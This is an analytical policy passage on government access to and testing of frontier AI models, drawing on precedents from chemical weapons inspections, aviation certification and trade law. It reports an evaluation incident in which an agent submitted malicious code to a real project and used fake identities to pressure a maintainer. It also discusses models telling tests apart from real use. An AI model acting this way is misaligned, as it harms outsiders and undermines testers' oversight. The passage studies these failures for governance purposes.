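Syria shows how much a country can hide from inspectors. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. International investigators later found that Syrian government forces had used sarin and chlorine after joining. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia used its veto at the UN Security Council to protect Syria from tougher measures. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 chemical weapons sites, compared with about 27 that Syria had declared. Inspectors therefore need a way to find undeclared sites as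 well as examine declared ones.

### Aircraft makers that test for the regulator

A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. A company that withholds the necessary data gets no certificate. But the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every calculation, so Congress lets it delegate tests and inspections. At Boeing, company employees do much of this work on the FAA's behalf.

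Delegation helps to protect secrets, because much of the data never leaves the company. The law also protects much of the data that companies do share with regulators. In 2023 a federal appeals court let the FAA refuse to give a passengers' group documents about its approval of changes to the Boeing 737 MAX, because the documents contained Boeing's confidential information.

The FAA first certified the 737 MAX in 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to lower speeds and gave it more control over the tail. In October 2019 an international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

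The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report describes how important information did not reach the FAA. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unexpected MCAS activation within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced potential undue pressure.

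The FAA was also slow to act on its own analysis. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, gave the FAA a say in which of their employees may act on its behalf, and set penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. These changes bring Boeing's arrangement closer to that of the Huawei centre, whose staff also worked for the company they were inspecting but reported hundreds of flaws in its products. GCHQ could veto the centre's recruits through security vetting, the centre controlled its own pay and promotions, and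 outside auditors checked its independence every year. The comparison suggests that a company can safely pay its inspectors if it does not manage them. However, AI testers working inside a developer would face pressure from launch dates that the Huawei centre's staff did not.

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some governments have promised in trade agreements not to demand source code. Under Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020, a country may not require a company from another member to hand over source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling its software. The ban is meant to stop governments from making foreign companies give up their secrets in return for market access.

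The article still lets regulators and courts require a company to make code available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided they guard against unauthorised disclosure. Canada could probably demand an American developer's code while investigating an incident, but a rule requiring every foreign developer to hand over its code before release would be harder to defend. The agreement's security exception might still protect such a rule. The article would not stop the United States from demanding code from its own companies.

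It is also unclear whether the article covers model weights. Weights don't look much like source code, so a government could argue that it may demand them freely. A developer would reply that weights express an algorithm and need the same protection. Evaluation through an API should raise no problem under either reading. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for similar clauses in World Trade Organization talks, partly to stay free to regulate technology companies.

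### How far the comparisons apply to AI models

Like the Huawei centre, an AI evaluator needs to show that the product it inspected is the one in use. Part of this is easier for an AI evaluator, because a trusted inspector could compare the cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights with that of the weights on the developer's servers. The evaluator would have to record the filters, instructions and tools around the model separately.

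The schedule of the Huawei inspections would not work for AI. The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years, but a developer can adjust a model or its filters every week. Resident bank examiners are a better precedent because they can see changes as they happen. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, with periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as a company's safety culture, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring of the rest. But bank examiners apply agreed accounting rules and minimum capital levels, and AI testers have no equivalent.

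Managed access suits AI well when officials have a narrow question. A tester can check whether a model can break into a practice network without seeing how the company trained it, just as a chemical inspector doesn't need to learn the recipe for a drug. The treaty's timetable suits AI much less well. Chemical plants have heavy equipment and leave residues, so inspectors may still find something after waiting 108 hours. In that time, a developer could copy a suspicious model to another data centre and delete the original without anyone at the gate noticing. Inspectors would need the company's computer logs preserved from the moment of the request. They would also need a way to find undeclared models, because satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what it is running.

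Copying also limits what officials can do when an inspection finds a problem. The FAA can ground aircraft in service, and bank regulators can take control of a failing bank. A government can similarly make a developer switch off a model that runs only on the developer's servers. But once someone has published or stolen the weights, officials cannot recall every copy, so testing before release matters more for AI than for aircraft or banks.

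The case for delegating tests is at least as strong for AI developers as for Boeing, because AI developers have most of the engineers and computers that a thorough evaluation needs. However, the FAA can check a manufacturer's work against detailed standards and decades of accident reports. A government that relied on an AI developer's tests would have much less to check them against, so it would have more trouble noticing that an important result was missing. It could reduce this risk by choosing some tests itself, repeating a random sample of the developer's tests, and making it illegal to withhold an alarming result.

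People can deceive inspectors of banks, chemical plants and phone equipment, but an AI model may behave differently under test without anyone planning it. The closest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. AI evaluators could likewise compare a model's test results with records of its ordinary use. However, those records contain customers' private conversations, and before release the only ordinary use is by the developer's own staff.

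## Risks that access creates

Testing a model can do damage even when the developer has agreed to it or a law requires it. The most obvious danger is that someone steals what the government has learned.

### Government systems as targets

Government testing puts some secrets from several AI companies in one place, so a spy could steal them without breaking into each company. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target federal systems that concentrate model details and data on cyber threats. Some of this concentration is deliberate, since the June 2026 executive order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to collect information on AI-related software flaws and threats.

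Testers who work through an API have logins for versions of the model with the safeguards off, notes on which requests got past the filters, and lists of flaws that the model found in other people's software. They don't have the weights, which would be the most valuable thing to steal. Of what they do have, the lists of flaws may be the most dangerous to lose, because a criminal who stole one could use it without any AI model until the software's makers had released fixes and their customers had installed them.

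No theft from CAISI or UK AISI is publicly known, but other government agencies have had serious breaches. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. In January 2024 an intruder got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans, though CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data.

The closest precedent is the loss of the NSA's hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing in 2016. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, used one of these tools and disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England. Many organisations had not installed a patch that Microsoft had issued two months earlier. Few AI developers know as much about security as the NSA, but the NSA's loss shows that classifying a developer's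 secrets does not guarantee their safety.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven risks of outside access, ranging from theft of the model to access that persists after the test. The paper, written for the British defence institute RUSI with Google's support, sets out safeguards that follow familiar security principles: giving testers only the access they need, ending it on a fixed date and keeping as little data as possible.

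The paper covers private evaluators but not government regulators, to whom some of these controls would be harder to apply. A developer can sue a private evaluator for breach of contract, but the June order gives it no right to sue the government. Officials also have reason to keep old data so they can compare each new model with the last. They could keep their own questions and the scores but delete the model's answers and the logins. This would leave less for a thief to steal, but it would also make disputed scores harder to recheck.

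### The test that reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI compared a new practice network with an older one by having seven models try to break in and find a protected piece of data. It ran the task 122 times. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations in ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test, then used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world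 harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The actions began on July 25, but the institute did not notice until July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. They had no system for watching the agents as they worked. Such a system might have caught the problem days earlier.

The institute accepted part of the blame. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task within those limits. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. It had also judged open internet access acceptable for those earlier models and was slow to reconsider as models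 became more capable.

The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on October 23. Järviniemi and colleagues ran simulated replays in which Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as unreal. They found similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models, so testers can't remove the risk just by avoiding Mythos 5.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" and reported that its newer models began the same attack far less often in replays. This is encouraging, but a replay is a test, and Mythos 5.2, one of the newer models, often raises the possibility that it is being tested. Its good behaviour in replays is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat real targets.

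After the incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was able to resume most of its testing by October 1. With help from the NCSC, it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. In its October analysis, AISI (2026) called these protections essential because a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It recommends using credentials that expire quickly and practising how to shut a test down.

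Tighter controls that leave an agent with little or no internet access may cause a test to understate what the model can do, because a real attacker wouldn't face those limits. Testers can restore some realism by putting copies of useful websites and tools inside the practice network, but they have to guess what the agent will need.

Companies' own tests carry the same danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which a misconfigured outside test environment let Claude models reach real systems. Government access adds another place where people run dangerous tests and must contain them. Independent investigation can help all testers learn from the failures. Anthropic gave METR at least eight weeks to examine the company's incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff. UK AISI said it also intended to have METR review the July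 test.

### When the tester is also a user

People whose job is to break into foreign networks are well placed to judge whether a model can do the same. The UK AI Security Institute cites this kind of national security expertise as a reason for states to run their own tests. But if a model does well in the tests, the same people may want to use it for their own operations.

The NSA is in this position. Its director decides which models are covered, and the presidential memorandum of June 5 is meant to give national security staff, including the NSA's, broad access to the best models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the June order directs agencies to assess how models might serve both offensive and defensive cyber operations. There is no public evidence that the NSA has spied using a model submitted for testing, and no known public rule separates its testers from its hackers.

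The two roles conflict most sharply when a model under test finds an unknown flaw in widely used software. The agency can report the flaw so that the maker can fix it, protecting the software's users, or keep it secret and use it to spy. American agencies settle such questions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which departments including Commerce and the Treasury weigh the case for disclosure.

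The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the software flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them. It had reportedly used the flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years before it warned Microsoft. A committee that weighs flaws one at a time would struggle to keep up with a model that finds hundreds in a week.

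NIST, CAISI's parent, has already lost trust by working closely with the NSA. In 2006 it published a standard that included a random-number generator the NSA had promoted. Cryptographers soon showed that whoever had chosen the generator's constants might be able to predict its output and so read messages that relied on it. NIST advised people to stop using it in 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened suspicions that the weakness was deliberate. Outside advisers later told NIST that it could consult the NSA but had to be able to reject its advice. CAISI would need the same freedom when the NSA has an interest in the result of a model's test.

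The June order calls for rules on how officials may use a model, but the framework meant to contain them has not been published. A testing agreement could forbid the government from using the submitted copy in operations, and require testers to report every flaw they find in commercial software unless senior officials approve an exception. An inspector general could check the logs, so the developer would not have to see classified questions. The ban would deprive the NSA of a head start but little else, since it could buy the model later like any other customer.

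Britain separates model evaluation from intelligence work more clearly. UK AISI has no intelligence mission, although the NCSC, which helped it improve its security, is part of a spy agency.

### Who controls the testers

In June 2026, the week after President Trump signed the executive order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. The *Journal* named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials responsible, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that numerous agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

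Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. CAISI was in a weak position to resist. According to ABC News, the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs CAISI.

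In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. But a Commerce official said Secretary Lutnick had invited the same two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre, which would mean that sharing control had not solved the problems.

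The Associated Press story of November 8 about informal reporting to the White House relies on two anonymous former officials. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Instead, it pointed to Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" and a risk report he had commissioned from his science advisers.

An official who helped stop CAISI's publications would now also oversee some of its senior staff, who may hesitate to send him a result he won't like. No public report shows that anyone has changed a finding. Closer contact between officials and testers could also improve decisions. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, although CAISI's researchers, according to Anthropic, thought its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Officials might have acted differently if they had heard from their own testers first.

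The centre's published work doesn't show whether this has happened. In late 2024 the centre and its British counterpart published joint reports on tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. Since the June instruction it has published assessments of Chinese models, but it is not known to have published a report on an American company's unreleased model. Political pressure or confidentiality terms in the companies' agreements could explain that pattern. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

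The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls on Congress to set testing standards and establish clear leadership and accountability. It argues that only Congress could create and fund an independent testing authority. It also warns that some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

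To be independent, an evaluator also needs enough staff to judge a model without the developer's help. The Brennan Center reports that CISA, one of the agencies setting up the classified tests, has lost a third of its workforce. Congress could try to protect a director from dismissal, but the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to do that. A legal duty to publish results on a fixed schedule might last longer, because officials would have to break the law openly to suppress a report.

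### What publication would reveal

The concern behind the June pause is partly justified. A report explaining how testers got past a filter would help anyone who wanted to do the same, and a list of unpatched software flaws would help attackers even more. Criminals could also use high scores to choose which model to misuse, though developers advertise their models' abilities anyway.

But CAISI could withhold these details and still publish results. Its 2025 report on DeepSeek gave the percentage of malicious requests that each model obeyed, and UK AISI published how often Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack. An attacker couldn't learn from either figure how to get the same result. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars, publishes the data and sets standards. The comparison works for scores but not for methods, because publishing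 a method could help attackers, whereas crash-test data doesn't help anyone cause an accident.

When an evaluator keeps everything secret, outsiders cannot correct its mistakes or see whether it treats companies alike. Other testers also learn less. UK AISI published its account of the July test a week after the discovery and noted that its choices, including open internet access, had been common practice. If the institute had kept quiet, other laboratories might have gone on testing in the same way without knowing the danger.

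Software security offers a workable compromise. Researchers who find a flaw often give the software's maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing the details. AI testers could similarly publish the scores, the version tested and the length of the test when a model comes out, and describe a way around the model's safeguards only after the developer has fixed it. Some findings, such as a model's help with a biological weapon, may never be safe to describe. Congressional committees and inspectors general with security clearance could still check these findings, but they would need technical staff to do it well.

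### After a model passes

A government test usually answers a few narrow questions. CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, so a good result doesn't show whether the model gives sound medical advice. A hospital that hears only that "the US government tested this model" may not realise that. Models can also mislead the testers. In one study, the UK AI Security Institute found that every model it examined could, when prompted, reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real use.

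Even the government has not always been reassured by a completed test. US officials worked with Anthropic for weeks before the release of Fable 5, yet the Commerce Department acted against the model three days after it went on sale. Testers can reduce misunderstandings by stating which version they examined, what they looked for and what they left out. The testing agreement could also forbid the developer from advertising the result as an endorsement.

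Suppose a model passes a government test and a criminal later uses it to help shut down a hospital. In the United States, the victims could sue the criminal and perhaps the developer, though to hold the developer liable they would have to show that it was at fault or that its product was defective. Passing the test would normally be evidence in the developer's favour, but not a complete defence.

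Formal approval can give a company more protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a heart catheter's full federal approval blocked most claims under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had let claims proceed over a pacemaker part that had gone through a much lighter review. Both decisions were based on the federal statute for medical devices. Voluntary AI testing has no such statute and is closer to the lighter review, so people should still be able to sue the developer. If Congress created a licensing system, developers would have reason to ask for the stronger protection in return, and victims could lose their claims if Congress granted it.

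People harmed by an AI model would probably find it hard to sue the government for testing it negligently. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but not for decisions the law leaves to their judgement. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied that exception to regulators who had certified an airliner after checking only part of the manufacturer's work. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), it allowed a suit to proceed because the family alleged that officials had licensed a polio vaccine without the test data that the rules required. Officials seem to have wide discretion under the voluntary AI framework, so a court would probably apply the exception, as in *Varig*. A law that prescribed specific tests would leave the government more exposed to lawsuits if officials skipped one.

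The Act also excludes claims based on misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), homebuyers who had overpaid because of a careless government appraisal could not recover their money. A company that bought a model because officials had wrongly described it as safe would face the same obstacle. In practice, Congress, inspectors general and the press would have to hold the testers to account, which they can do only if they know what the testers did.

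The summer's incidents also raised the question of who is liable for harm during a test, according to The Record. If Mythos 5's malicious code had got into the software project and damaged someone's computer, the victim could have blamed UK AISI, which had opened the internet connection and switched off the classifiers, or Anthropic, which had built the model. Britain has allowed negligence claims against the government since the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, but a victim abroad might have to sue in a British court. A testing agreement could decide in advance which side pays and require it to compensate outsiders without waiting for a judge to divide the blame.
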